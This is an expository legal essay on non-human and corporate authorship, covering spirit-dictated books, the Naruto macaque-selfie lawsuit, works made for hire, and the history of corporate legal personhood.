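Dawkins did not hold that Oliver's book had no copyright, and said that an author can still protect the arrangement, manner and style of a factual account. He found only a slight similarity between the books and thought that the owners would have failed on a direct comparison too, so it is hard to say how much the preface affected the outcome. Defector's *How AI Copyright Law Is Being Guided By Spirits From Atlantis* recounts that a federal judge nevertheless cited the case in 2023 when she rejected Stephen Thaler's copyright claim to a picture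 that he said no human had made.

A disclaimer is less damaging when the defendant has copied the actual words. In 1965 Helen Schucman, a psychologist at Columbia's medical centre in New York, began to hear a voice that told her to take notes. She later identified the voice as Jesus. Over seven years she filled nearly thirty notebooks with what she called "rapid inner dictation". A colleague typed up about 1,500 pages, which became *A Course in Miracles*.

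Penguin, which had paid $2.5 million for a licence, sued a Wisconsin church and its academy for copying the book, and the foundations behind the book joined the case. The academy argued that the text had a divine author and therefore no copyright. According to Frequencies' *A Course in Miracles* (2011), the academy also said that Jesus had told Schucman to keep her name off the book. Penguin's complaint, quoted in *A Timeline 1958*, stated, "The author of the Book is Helen Schucman." The claimants also argued that a human scribe had still been needed to transcribe and edit the material, according to *Can Christ own copyright poser*, a note on the case by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

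The federal trial court in New York dismissed the divine-authorship defence in July 2000, along with a defence that facts have no copyright. The church and academy still won after a trial in 2003. In *Penguin Books USA v. New Christian Church*, Sweet (2003) found that the book's early promoters had distributed copies before its official publication, and one of them put the number in the hundreds. Under the law of the time, giving copies to the public without a copyright notice could put a book in the public domain. In the summer of 1975, Schucman had passed on an instruction about copyright to a colleague: "he says it must be copyrighted."

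In 2014, however, the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt upheld the copyright in the same book, ruling for one of the American foundations against a German foundation that had published passages from it. Techdirt's *German Court* (2014) reports that the German foundation had relied on Schucman's denial that she was the author. Her denial therefore did not defeat the copyright in either country.

### The committee and the celestial beings

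*The Urantia Book* contains 196 papers and is 2,097 pages long. Early in the twentieth century an unidentified man consulted William Sadler, a Chicago psychiatrist, who came to believe that celestial beings were speaking through his patient. Sadler formed a small group, the Contact Commission, to study the messages. A larger group called the Forum read drafts and submitted questions. Sadler and other members then set up the Urantia Foundation, which published the book in 1955.

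In 1990 Kristen Maaherra copied the entire text of The Urantia Book onto computer disks as a study aid and gave them away. The Urantia Foundation sued her. Both sides believed that celestial beings had written the book. Maaherra admitted copying it but argued that a text without human creativity could not have a copyright.

The federal trial judge in Arizona disagreed. In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra*, Urbom (1995) held that the book was creative and not copied from anything else, and that authorship did not have to "stem from human effort". He refused to say whether the book was a revelation, because either answer would go against someone's faith.

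A week later the same judge ruled for Maaherra on a different ground. When the book was published, American copyright lasted 28 years and then had to be renewed, normally by the author or the author's heirs. A publisher could renew only certain kinds of work, including works made for hire and composite works, which are collections of separate contributions. The Foundation had renewed the copyright in 1983 as the owner of a work made for hire. Urbom found that nobody had hired the patient, who had come to Sadler for treatment, and that the Foundation could not show how it had acquired the papers.

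The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra*. Judge Schroeder (1997) observed that the copyright laws "do not expressly require 'human' authorship". That remark was dictum, because she went on to say that in this case "some element of human creativity must have occurred". She required this because a "worldly entity" can infringe a copyright only by copying something that another worldly entity created. The judge in Thaler's case also used her passage on human creativity.

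Schroeder held that the Contact Commission had supplied the human creativity, because its members had chosen and worded the questions, which helped to shape the papers and their order. The book therefore qualified as a compilation, a work whose originality lies in the selection and arrangement of existing material. The standard for originality is very low, although the Supreme Court held in 1991 that an alphabetical telephone directory does not meet it. The commission had transferred its rights to the Foundation with the printing plates, and the Foundation's mistake on the renewal form did not invalidate the renewal.

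The copyright in a compilation covers the selection and arrangement of the material but not the material itself. It could still stop Maaherra from copying words that everyone in the case agreed no human had written, because she had copied all 196 papers in their original order, and therefore their arrangement. The Ninth Circuit's opinion, as Maaherra's own *September 1, 1997 Maaherra Motion* quotes it, compares a single revelation taken out of the book to a "fact", which anyone may use. The same limit applies to the biologist who picks one leopard picture out of 4,000.

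Many of the cases in between are uncertain. Suppose a reader printed all 196 papers in alphabetical order by title. She would have copied every word of the papers but very little of their order in the book. The Foundation would have to argue that the questions had also shaped the contents of each paper.

### How much did the human add?

Eve and Schroeder reasoned in much the same way:

1. Decline to decide whether the spirit exists or said anything.
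2. Find the nearest human contributor.
3. Decide whether that human added enough to be an author.

Courts sensibly avoid deciding whether a spirit wrote the book, since they cannot question a spirit and should not choose between religions. Which human they credit instead depends heavily on what the parties say. Justice Eve credited the woman who wrote the text down. In the Ninth Circuit case, the court credited a committee, even though a patient had written at least some of the papers by hand.

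The Foundation had encouraged that choice by telling the trial court that the patient had contributed no copyrightable expression. It had no good evidence that he had transferred his rights to it, so it was better off if he had none. Urbom accepted the argument and called the patient "a mere scribe". Cummins's own beliefs also made her a mere scribe, but she won her case.

The third step received little attention in either case. Eve relied on Cummins's ability to turn the messages into archaic English. Bond's whole defence was that the spirit had supplied the form as well as the substance, so Eve was assuming the point in dispute. The assumption is reasonable in a court that ignores spirits, because the English could then have come only from Cummins or perhaps Bond.

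There was better evidence of human work on *A Course in Miracles*. Schucman and another psychologist, Kenneth Wapnick, spent thirteen or fourteen months revising its grammar, paragraphs and headings. But the trial was about who had received copies, not whether this editing was creative. In any case, changes to grammar and paragraphing would be a weak basis for owning the copyright in 1,500 pages of someone else's words.

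The Ninth Circuit's finding is the weakest. In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra*, a note in a Berkeley law journal, Rbee (1998) calls the court's reasoning "too perfunctory". She points out that, according to the trial court's decision, the Foundation had admitted that the celestial "personalities" decided which questions to consider and what to include in the text, and Urbom had found that the papers came before the questions. On those facts, the celestial beings arranged the text as well as writing it, and Rbee suspects that the judges were eager to find a human owner. She suggests treating the book as an interview instead, since courts have often given interviewers copyright in their compilations of other people's answers. That would still require evidence that the interviewers had done something original.

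One possible defense of the Ninth Circuit's decision also implies that the copyright first belonged to the patient, not the committee. The defense is that a court which will not credit spirits with writing should not credit them with editing either, so some human must have decided what went into the book. By the same reasoning, some human must have written the words, and the obvious candidate is the patient.

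A jury in Oklahoma later heard evidence on what the committee had done. In 1999 the Michael Foundation, led by Harry McMullan, a disaffected former believer, reprinted 76 of the papers as *Jesus: A New Revelation*. It argued in a brief that the commission had contributed nothing to the text, and that the reprint took none of the commission's arrangement anyway. This time both sides agreed that the patient had composed the book. The Urantia Foundation, which had once said that he contributed nothing copyrightable, now argued that he had written separate works and transferred his rights. Dawkins had not let Oliver's successors change their story for a lawsuit.

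The jury heard that the commission had typed the papers exactly as the patient delivered them, correcting only spelling and capital letters. He had announced beforehand that he would produce a book, and had asked for the questions himself. The jurors decided that the book was neither a composite work nor a commissioned one, so only the patient's heirs could have renewed the copyright, and they had not. In *Michael Foundation v. Urantia Foundation* (2003), the Tenth Circuit upheld the verdict, which left the book in the public domain.

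That decision does not formally contradict the Ninth Circuit's. The jurors had to classify the book for renewal purposes, not decide whether the commission had been creative, and the appeal judges considered only whether the evidence could support the verdict. The ruling is not binding precedent, and one of the three judges dissented because he would have followed the Ninth Circuit. But the jury had heard testimony indicating that the commission had done very little of the selecting and arranging on which the Ninth Circuit had relied.

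The Urantia Foundation had also tried to call a witness who would have testified that she had once read Sadler's secret journals, which had disappeared from a locked filing cabinet in 1979, and that in them the patient "disclaimed any copyright in the papers". The trial judge excluded her evidence because the Foundation had produced it four and a half days into the trial, after the other side had finished presenting its case.

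## The macaque's photographs

A macaque, unlike a spirit, certainly exists and could certainly press a button on a camera. The dispute over the "monkey selfies" became confusing because people ran together three separate claims:

- A particular crested macaque, whom PETA called Naruto, took the pictures.
- He was their author in law.
- He could sue over them.

Even if a macaque pressed the button, the author might be the man who set up the camera. An author can sue only if a statute allows it, and the courts decided that Naruto, the macaque, could not sue. Only one judge decided whether Naruto was an author, and no court investigated whether he had taken the pictures.

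### What happened in Sulawesi

David Slater, a British wildlife photographer, spent several days following a troop of macaques in a reserve on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. In July 2011 British newspapers printed close-ups of the grinning monkeys and reported that they had taken the pictures themselves, in some versions after stealing the camera. Slater quickly played this down, telling Amateur Photographer that the camera had been on a tripod and that the macaques "accidentally took the shots" by playing with its cable release, a remote shutter button, while he was fending off others.

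By 2014 he was describing the photographs as more deliberate than he had before. He told the BBC, in remarks that the American public-radio company PRI (2014) also published, that the troop had accepted him and he had thought the animals could take their own photograph, so he had put the camera on a tripod, framed the shot and got the exposure right. On his blog, which Smithsonian Magazine quotes, he added that he had fitted a very wide-angle lens and a flashgun and set the autofocus to follow movement, hoping for a close-up of a face.

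Both accounts can be true, since macaques could accidentally set off a camera that Slater had prepared. But in 2014 he was arguing about ownership, which gave him a reason to stress his preparations. In 2011 the funnier story had helped sell the pictures, and he later said he had gone along with it partly to publicize conservation. The mediums had the same difficulty when they credited a book to a more interesting author and then needed to claim it as their own.

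Even the date of the photographs is uncertain. The courts dated them to 2011, but Amateur Photographer reported in July of that year that they had been taken three years earlier.

### Wikimedia and the Copyright Office

A volunteer soon copied the pictures to Wikimedia Commons, the free image library that supplies Wikipedia, and marked them as having no copyright because no human had made them. After Slater objected, an administrator removed the pictures, but other volunteers restored them. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the library, refused to take them down. Slater told the BBC that he had earned £2,000 from the photograph in its first year and had since lost at least £10,000 because people could use it for free.

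The Foundation reasoned that a non-human cannot hold a copyright, and that a work is in the public domain if no human can hold its copyright. Both statements may be right, but they don't defeat Slater's claim, because he is human and wanted the copyright for himself. The Foundation also needed to show that whoever presses the button is the author.

The US Copyright Office released a draft of a new manual for its examiners that August and finished it in December. The Office stated that it would register only works created by a human being. Its examples of works it would refuse include "a photograph taken by a monkey" and a mural painted by an elephant. Kravets (2016), in a report for the technology site Ars Technica, took this to mean that Slater could not own the pictures, but the manual does not establish that. Slater and Wikimedia disagreed about whether he or the macaque had taken the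 photograph in the relevant sense, and the example applies only if a monkey did. The Office's rule on automatic processes excludes only those without creative human input, so Slater could still argue that he had supplied some.

### PETA's lawsuit

In September 2015 PETA sued Slater, his company and Blurb, the self-publishing website he had used to make a book containing the pictures. Antje Engelhardt, a primatologist who had studied the Sulawesi macaques for over a decade, joined PETA in suing as Naruto's next friend. They asked a federal trial court in San Francisco to declare Naruto the author and owner of the photographs, award him the defendants' profits and let PETA and Engelhardt administer his copyright.

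The Northern District of California's *Naruto v. David John Slater et al* (2016) summarises the allegations that Naruto had grown up around tourists with cameras, had pressed the shutter release several times on purpose, and understood the connection between pressing it, the noise and the change in his reflection in the lens. Even if all of this was true, he may have been playing with the sound and his reflection. None of the allegations means that he knew a picture would result, and the streamer in *Stebbins* lost because he had not known that he was recording.

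Blurb (2015) questioned whether PETA had the right monkey. Naruto is male, but Slater's book describes the photographer as "she", and PETA's own president had called the animal female. Neither PETA nor Engelhardt claimed to have been there when the pictures were taken. If the pictures dated from 2008, Naruto, who was six when PETA sued, would have been a newborn at most. The judges never had to resolve any of this because they decided the case on the facts PETA alleged.

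PETA told the court that a photograph's author is typically "the person who sets up and snaps the shutter". According to Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' articles, Slater's lawyers replied that Slater had done the setting up. PETA was assuming that the same individual does both jobs. *Nottage v Jackson* had left open who the author is when two people split the jobs, and PETA alleged facts in which one of the two was a macaque.

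Judge William Orrick called PETA's argument a "stretch" at a hearing in January 2016 and, as Kravets reports, said the matter was for Congress and the president. In his written order, he noted that the Copyright Act never mentions animals, that higher courts had repeatedly referred to "persons" or "human beings" when discussing authors, and that the Copyright Office took the same view. He concluded that Naruto "is not an 'author' within the meaning of the Copyright Act" and could not sue under it.

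The judgments Orrick quoted are weaker support than they look, because their judges were choosing between rival human claimants or organisations and had no reason to consider animals in their wording. But PETA could not cite any decision that treated an animal as an author. It appealed. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, records that PETA called the case a "vital step" towards fundamental rights for animals.

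### The settlement

The appeal judges heard the case in July 2017, and the hearing went badly for PETA. PETA and Slater settled that September, with Slater promising macaque charities 25 percent of his future revenue from the pictures. The promise was probably not worth much, since by then he was reportedly earning about £100 from them every few months. In a joint statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, he and PETA said they both supported expanding the legal rights of animals.

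When the parties asked the Ninth Circuit to drop the appeal and set aside Orrick's ruling, PETA argued that the ruling should not bind Naruto because he had taken no part in the settlement. The judges refused the request, partly because a decision in a "developing area of the law" would help lower courts. They added in a footnote that Naruto, if he could understand what had happened, might sue PETA for putting its own interests before his.

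### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

The Ninth Circuit issued its opinion in April 2018. The two judges in the majority began with PETA's claim to be Naruto's next friend. Engelhardt had said she had known Naruto since his birth, but she had withdrawn from the case in 2016, and PETA claimed no closer relationship with him than with any other animal. At the hearing, PETA's lawyer offered to add facts about a relationship if the case went back to the trial court. The judges refused because PETA had agreed not to amend its complaint, apparently to get an earlier appeal.

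A closer relationship with the macaque would not have helped PETA. In *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990), a death-row prisoner tried to appeal on behalf of another who did not want to appeal, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused to allow next friends beyond what Congress had authorised. The statute that authorises them for prisoners challenging their detention does not mention animals, and neither does the federal rule for minors and incompetent persons.

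The majority nevertheless continued with the case. A court can use other means, such as a lawyer, to protect someone who cannot conduct a lawsuit, and competent lawyers had argued for Naruto. The whales in *Cetacean Community v. Bush* had no next friend, only a self-appointed lawyer. The majority thought it would be absurd to turn Naruto away for having an inadequate next friend when the court had heard the whales without one. The result is still strange, because an animal cannot have a next friend in a federal court in the western states, yet the lack of one does not stop its case. The judges did not explain who should instruct the animal's lawyer.

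The majority needed little further argument to find that Naruto had constitutional standing. PETA had alleged that he owned the photographs and had lost money because others sold them, and a judgment in his favour could remedy the loss. These allegations were enough under *Cetacean Community*, which the majority followed reluctantly.

Blurb had objected that Naruto suffered no injury, because a monkey cannot license a photograph or sell one at auction. A baby cannot do those things either, but she still loses something if a stranger sells copies of a picture she has inherited. However, an adult can spend the baby's money on her, and Naruto, a wild macaque, had nobody to do that for him.

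The case therefore depended on whether the Copyright Act lets animals sue. *Cetacean Community* had quoted a Massachusetts judge who dismissed a claim brought in the name of a dolphin called Kama. If Congress and the president had meant to let animals sue, the judge wrote, "they could, and should, have said so plainly." The Ninth Circuit turned this into a general rule that animals can sue under a statute only if it plainly states that they can. Naruto lost because the Copyright Act does not state this.

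The majority said that *Cetacean Community* had not relied on the word "person" in the statutes it considered. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier opinion, which quotes two definitions of "person" at length and notes that one of them excludes animals. PETA therefore had a respectable argument that copyright was different, because the Copyright Act protects "authors" and never defines the word. PETA also argued that the whales had been suing the government, and that courts interpret permission to sue the government narrowly. The majority replied that the earlier court had not given this as a reason.

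The judges also relied on the Act's provisions on families. These let an author's widow or widower, children ("whether legitimate or not") and grandchildren inherit certain rights, including the right to cancel an old transfer of the copyright. The judges thought such words imply that authors are human, since animals do not marry or have legal heirs.

### Would a company pass the same test?

American law treats a company as the author of works its employees make, even though companies do not marry or have children. PETA told the Ninth Circuit that non-human authors, such as film studios and music publishers, had brought most of the copyright cases that reached the Supreme Court. It argued that because the Copyright Act lets companies sue without expressly authorising them to, animals should not need express authorisation either.

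The majority answered in a footnote that the plain-statement rule applies to animals regardless of how the Act treats companies. It added that the Supreme Court has held companies to be "persons" and that humans form and own them.

The Act's words about families cannot exclude every non-human author, because film studios can be authors. Read with the rest of the Act, they are still some evidence against animal authorship. When Congress made companies authors, it adapted the rules for them: it gave their works a fixed term and excluded those works from the provisions on cancelling old transfers. It made no such changes for animals, which suggests that it was not thinking of them.

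The majority's point about "persons" is also sound, although the cases it cited concerned political speech and religious freedom. Congress has provided that "person" in a federal statute normally includes a company, and the Copyright Act treats "the employer or other person" for whom a work was made as its author. The wording therefore covers companies, even if no sentence in the Act does so as directly as the judges required for animals.

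The remaining answer, that humans form and own companies, concerns what companies are rather than what Congress wrote. It helps explain why judges readily let companies sue, since people's money is at stake. It also shows that the plain-statement rule rests on an assumption that lawsuits are for people and their organisations, which is why judges keep animals out when the Act is silent.

Apart from that assumption, the ruling depends on whether Congress has given animals statutory standing. Neither Naruto's intelligence nor the way the picture was taken made a difference. A chimpanzee that had planned and composed a photograph would have lost for the same reason, and Congress could give both animals standing by adding one sentence to the statute.

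In another footnote, the majority came closer to a claim about animals themselves, writing that they have no "cognizable interests" (interests a court can recognise) and so cannot sue unless Congress decides otherwise. The exception is puzzling, because Congress cannot let a claimant sue without a real injury, and a creature with no recognisable interests could hardly have one. The footnote also contradicts the precedent the judges were following, so there they were describing the law as they would have liked it to be.

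### Judge Smith's objection

N. Randy Smith, the third judge on the Ninth Circuit panel, called the suit frivolous and agreed that it had to end, but he thought the court had no power to consider the Copyright Act at all. People who sue must normally have been injured themselves. A next friend is a narrow exception, but PETA had no injury of its own and no valid claim to be Naruto's next friend, so nobody before the court had authority to bring the case.

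Smith relied on two precedents. The Supreme Court had dismissed *Whitmore* for lack of jurisdiction, and in 2002 the Ninth Circuit had dismissed a case that clergy, lawyers and professors brought for prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, without deciding what rights the prisoners had. The majority replied that those cases involved human prisoners and a statute that expressly provides for next friends, and that *Cetacean Community* had let animals into court without a next friend. But nobody had raised the issue in that case, and Smith pointed out that a court's unstated assumption does not set a precedent.

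Smith also distinguished the cases in which courts had accepted a lawyer in place of a next friend. In each, the vulnerable person had either sued or been sued. Naruto had neither sued nor been sued. Smith added that many injured people choose not to sue, and that their choice does not entitle a stranger to sue for them. A stranger who sues badly and loses may also prevent the injured party from bringing the claim later.

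Smith seems to have had the better argument on the precedents. But his solution was awkward, because dismissing the appeal and setting aside Orrick's ruling would have given PETA and Slater exactly what they had requested after they settled.

Smith's larger fear was that advocates would use animals for their own ends. Judges can presume that a prisoner wants to be free and that a baby would want to keep her inheritance, because humans know roughly what other humans want. They have no similar basis for deciding whether a macaque wants a copyright. An organisation could therefore attribute its own aims to the animal, which could never contradict it. Smith quoted an earlier warning by Justice Rehnquist that a next friend may turn the real party into a "pawn". PETA had promised the court to fulfil the duties of a next friend, but then settled without Naruto and tried to have the ruling against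 him vacated.

PETA's conduct is good evidence for that fear. But Smith's argument is stronger for property than for bodily harm. A person can suppose, without understanding whales deeply, that they would rather not have sonar damage their tissues, and people who sue for the release of captive chimpanzees and elephants make a similar inference. Smith also asked whether animals with property would have to pay tax on it. A baby with royalties may also owe tax, which an adult pays for her, so the difficulty is again who may act for the animal.

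The majority agreed with Smith that letting animals sue is bad policy, and urged the rest of the court to reconsider *Cetacean Community*. One judge called for a vote on rehearing the case before a larger panel, although no party had asked for one. In August 2018 the Ninth Circuit announced that the proposal had failed to win a majority, so *Cetacean Community* remained precedent.

### Who owned the pictures?

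The appeal did not settle whether an animal can be an author. In considering constitutional standing, the judges accepted PETA's allegation that Naruto was an author, but they held that he could not sue anyway. Orrick's ruling that Naruto was not an author is a trial judge's decision, which other courts need not follow. Some lawyers in disputes over AI have cited the appeal as requiring human authorship, but it did not decide that question.

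No court decided whether Slater owned the photographs, because he could defeat Naruto's claim without proving his own. In 2014 a spokesperson for the UK's Intellectual Property Office said that ownership would depend on whether Slater had made a creative contribution, which a court would have to decide. Nicholas O'Donnell, an American art lawyer, doubted that the Copyright Office's monkey example would rule out copyright for a photographer who deliberately left a camera where an animal would set it off.

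If Slater's 2014 account is accurate, he has a good claim to authorship. He wanted a close-up of a macaque's face, chose the lens, framing, focus and flash for it, and got the picture he planned. The macaque supplied its expression and the moment of exposure, but Zapruder, who filmed President Kennedy's assassination, did not control Kennedy's expression either. Slater has a stronger claim than a biologist who leaves a camera on a tree for a month, because he was beside the tripod and planning this kind of picture.

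The claim is weaker if the photographs were taken by accident while he was busy with other monkeys. A judge would have to compare his remarks from 2011 with his later explanations, and would probably want to see the other pictures from the session. If most were also well-framed close-ups, they would support his story that he had set up the camera to take such pictures.

His opponents would also quote a caption in his book that describes a macaque as "[p]osing to take its own photograph". That would be embarrassing but should not be decisive. Helen Schucman sincerely denied being the author of *A Course in Miracles*, and her denial did not defeat the copyright.

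## Corporations as authors and as persons

PETA's best argument for the macaque was a comparison with film studios. Under American law, a studio is the deemed author of its employees' films, which means the law treats it as the author although other people created the work. The studio therefore owns the copyright from the start.

Treating a company as the author has a different effect from letting it buy the copyright, and the difference can appear decades later. A novelist who sells her copyright is still the author, and under American law she or her heirs can usually cancel the sale after thirty-five years. An employed scriptwriter has no sale to cancel, because his employer owned the copyright from the start.

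Deemed authorship decides who gets the copyright, but the creativity that a copyright requires still has to come from the studio's employees. The example of the studios therefore supported PETA's argument less than PETA suggested, because it shows only that a non-human can hold an author's rights when humans have done the creative work.

### How employers became authors

In *Nottage v Jackson*, the court held that a photographic company was not the author of a cricket team's picture taken by its employee. The copyright scholar Jaszi cites the judgment to show that employer authorship is a fairly recent idea. Some American judges also favoured employees. In 1862 a federal court in New York held that the playwright Dion Boucicault owned *The Octoroon*, although he had written it while working for the theatre that staged it.

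Other judges were already beginning to accept that employers could own the copyright in their employees' work. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), the leading modern decision, traces work made for hire to cases from 1852 and 1899 in which no one disputed that the people who produced the works were employees. In *Bleistein*, the circus poster case of 1903, the Court accepted that an employer owned the copyright in advertisements an employee had designed on the job.

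Congress wrote the rule into the Copyright Act of 1909, which counted the employer as an "author" when a work was made for hire. Until then, a judge could give an employer the copyright by finding an implied agreement to transfer it. Under the Act, no transfer was needed because the employer was the author. Congress did not define "employer" or "works made for hire", and for decades courts applied the rule only to regular employees. When a customer commissioned a work from a freelancer, courts generally presumed that the freelancer had agreed to transfer the copyright with the work.

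The legal historian Catherine Fisk connects the shift to employer ownership with the growth of large firms. *Working Knowledge*, her history of employees' inventions and writings from 1800 to 1930, describes how early judges tended to see a skilled employee as an independent man whose knowledge was his own. Later judges were dealing with businesses that employed dozens of salaried writers, illustrators and engineers, and they treated taking the job as transferring the rights to the employer. This suited publishers of maps, directories, encyclopaedias and advertising, who no longer had to buy the rights from each contributor. The contributors got their wages and usually no share of later sales.

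Employees who did not own their work could still bargain for credit. *Writing for Hire* (Fisk, 2016) compares writers in film, television and advertising, who seldom owned what they wrote. The Hollywood screenwriters' union won control over who received screen credit, while advertising copywriters had no union and mostly stayed anonymous. A screenwriter can therefore receive credit on screen for a film whose legal author is the studio.

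By 1955 about 40 percent of American copyright registrations were for works made for hire. When Congress set out to replace the 1909 Act, publishers wanted the rule to cover commissioned works too. Authors objected that publishers would refuse to print a book unless its writer signed away authorship. In a 1965 compromise, the authors accepted four categories of commissioned work, and the publishers made concessions on authors' rights to cancel old transfers. Congress later expanded the list to nine categories, including translations, atlases and contributions to films. In each case the parties must agree in writing.

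Under section 201(b) of the 1976 Act, the employer or commissioner of a work made for hire "is considered the author". The D.C. Circuit later gave weight to the word "considered" in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. A legislative bargain explains the Act's list of commissioned works that can be made for hire better than any theory of creativity does. A commissioned atlas can qualify and a commissioned statue cannot, although a sculptor is no more creative than a mapmaker in any sense that matters to copyright.

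### The family on the steam grate

The 1989 case concerned a commissioned statue. The Community for Creative Non-Violence (CCNV), a Washington association that campaigned against homelessness, wanted a modern Nativity scene for a Christmas pageant in 1985, with the holy family as homeless black people huddled on a steam grate. Mitch Snyder, one of CCNV's trustees, engaged the Baltimore sculptor James Earl Reid, who donated his own labour and agreed to keep the other costs to $15,000.

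CCNV had thought of the subject and the title, and influenced the details. Snyder took Reid to see how homeless people lay on the grates for warmth, and from then on Reid sketched only reclining figures. Reid proposed suitcases or shopping bags for the family's belongings, but CCNV insisted on a shopping cart. Nobody mentioned copyright. After the pageant, Snyder wanted to take the statue on tour, but Reid thought the material was too weak to survive it. Each then registered the copyright.

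The trial judge ruled for CCNV because Reid had produced what "they, not he, wanted". The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. Anyone who commissions a work can specify what it should be like, so a test based on control over the work would treat almost every commission as employment and make the list of nine categories pointless. If the test depended on how closely the customer had actually supervised the work, nobody could be sure who owned it until it was finished.

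The justices instead used the ordinary law of agency, which distinguishes employees from independent contractors by looking at the whole relationship. Reid was a skilled craftsman who used his own tools in his own studio. He worked for CCNV for less than two months, chose his own hours and hired his own assistants. CCNV could not give him other projects, paid him for a finished job, and provided no benefits and paid no payroll taxes. Only CCNV's influence over the statue suggested employment, and no single factor is decisive. Reid was therefore a contractor, and the statue was not a work made for hire. The justices left open whether he and CCNV were joint authors, and the two later settled.

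An organisation can therefore conceive a work and correct the drafts without being its deemed author. If an employee makes a work as part of the job, the organisation can be its deemed author even if nobody in management has seen it.

### Human authors in Germany and France

German law does not treat a company as the author of its employees' work. Section 7 of the Copyright Act makes the creator of a work its author, and only a human being can be a creator. The author cannot sell the copyright itself, although heirs can inherit it. A company gets rights to use what its employees make. For software, the statute gives the company all the economic rights unless the contract provides otherwise, but the programmer remains the author.

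France is closer to the United States in that a company can hold the author's rights in a collective work from the beginning. A collective work is one that a person or company initiates, directs and publishes under its own name, and in which many people's contributions merge so that no contributor has a separate right in the whole. Dictionaries and newspapers are the usual examples. However, France's highest civil court held in 2015 that a company cannot itself be an author.

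Companies do not need to be authors to exploit copyrights, since a German or French publisher can run much the same business as an American one. Similarly, under American patent law, the engineer is the inventor and the employer has to get the patent rights by agreement. Simmons explains that the law treats employees' inventions differently from their writings, and he would like Congress to add a doctrine of "inventions made for hire".

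### Personhood in instalments

Companies became legal persons in much the same piecemeal way. Courts and legislatures gave them particular abilities at different times and for different reasons.

The oldest of a corporation's legal abilities are owning property and suing. In 1816 New Hampshire tried to take over Dartmouth College by rewriting the charter that the British Crown had granted it in 1769. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) that the charter was a contract, which the Constitution protected from the state. Chief Justice John Marshall called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". He wrote that it had only the qualities its charter gave it, but that these let a changing group of people hold property and act as one individual. Corporations already had those abilities, but the decision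 made it harder for a legislature to take them back.

The law can also make a company, rather than its shareholders, liable for the company's debts. Aron Salomon, an English bootmaker, sold his business to a company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares. His wife and five children held one each because the statute required seven shareholders. The company also issued him £10,000 of secured debt, which ranked ahead of its ordinary creditors' claims, and when it failed, nothing was left for them. The lower courts regarded the company as a front and held Salomon responsible for its debts. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), the House of Lords reversed them. It held that the company was a different person from Salomon, even if he ran the business exactly as before, and that the creditors could have found out whom they were dealing with.

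Judges sometimes make owners pay a company's debts despite its separate legal status, which lawyers call piercing the veil. In *Gilford Motor Co v Horne* (1933), a former managing director who had promised not to solicit his old firm's customers used a new company to solicit them. The English Court of Appeal barred both him and the company from doing so. American courts consider whether owners mixed the company's money with their own, neglected corporate formalities or gave the company too little capital, and they usually also require some fraud or injustice.

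Courts rarely "pierce the veil" and hold owners liable for a company's debts solely because the company had too little capital. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man was hit by a taxi whose owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court would not let the man pursue the owner on that ground alone. Veil-piercing helps people deceived by a company more than people injured by one.

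Constitutional protection for corporations has an unusual history. *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) concerned a tax on railway property. According to the headnote, a summary that the court's reporter printed above the opinion, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that the justices all thought the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection applied to corporations and did not want to hear argument on the question. The opinion did not decide that question, because the railway won on the ground that state officials had wrongly included its fences in the assessment. Waite had let the reporter decide whether to mention the announcement.

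Later judges cited the case as if it had settled the matter. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) also cites it for companies' right to equal protection, although it describes the case only as noting the justices' agreement. Courts recognized companies' other constitutional rights separately, and denied them some. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court protected companies against unreasonable searches but denied them the privilege against self-incrimination.

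### Convicting a company

Criminal liability was harder to apply to corporations, because most crimes require a guilty mind. The New York Central Railroad's traffic managers had violated a federal statute by secretly refunding part of the published freight charge to a sugar company. A jury convicted the railroad and one of the managers, and the judge fined the railroad $108,000. The railroad objected that the fine really punished innocent shareholders, who had authorised nothing.

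In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a railroad's criminal conviction. Companies already had to pay for harm their employees did in the course of their work. The justices saw no reason why Congress could not also make a company criminally liable by attributing to it its managers' acts and intentions in setting rates as part of their jobs. They added that companies carried on most of the country's interstate trade, and that if companies could not be prosecuted, Congress would lose its only effective means of preventing the abuses the law targeted.

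English judges were more selective about whose acts counted as the company's. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords acquitted Tesco after a shop charged full price for washing powder advertised at a discount. The branch manager had been careless, but he was too junior to count as the company's directing mind. Under that rule, a large company could escape conviction more easily than a small one, whose owner is likely to work in the shop. A 2023 statute attributes economic crimes by senior managers to their companies.

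Both rules begin with a guilty human. They differ over how important that human has to be.

### When a company is not a "person"

In federal statutes, "person" includes companies "unless the context indicates otherwise". In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), a prisoners' council wanted to sue over the end of free tobacco for poor inmates, and asked to do so without paying court fees. The statute allowed this for a "person" who swore to being too poor to pay. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that only human beings qualified, reasoning that an association may have no money but cannot be poor in the sense of going without food or shelter.

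In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), AT&T tried to stop a regulator from releasing documents about it. Freedom of information law exempts some records whose release would invade "personal privacy", and the same law defines "person" to include companies. AT&T argued that "personal" must therefore cover companies as well. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. Chief Justice John Roberts observed that an adjective's meaning can diverge from that of its noun, as with "corny" and "corn", and that people often use "personal" to mean the opposite of "business".

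### Three theories and a company run by software

Lawyers have offered three general accounts of what a company is. Under the fiction theory, which Marshall's description supports, a company exists because the law creates it, and it has whatever abilities the law gives it. Under the group theory, it is a convenient name for the people who own it. Under the real entity theory, associated with the German legal historian Otto von Gierke, an organised group has a life and will of its own, which the law merely recognises.

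These theories were developed for companies staffed by people. But a small firm that rents out computer storage could be run by software that sets the prices, signs up the customers, pays the bills and hires a lawyer when somebody sues. Its only shareholder could be a retired dentist who never looks at it.

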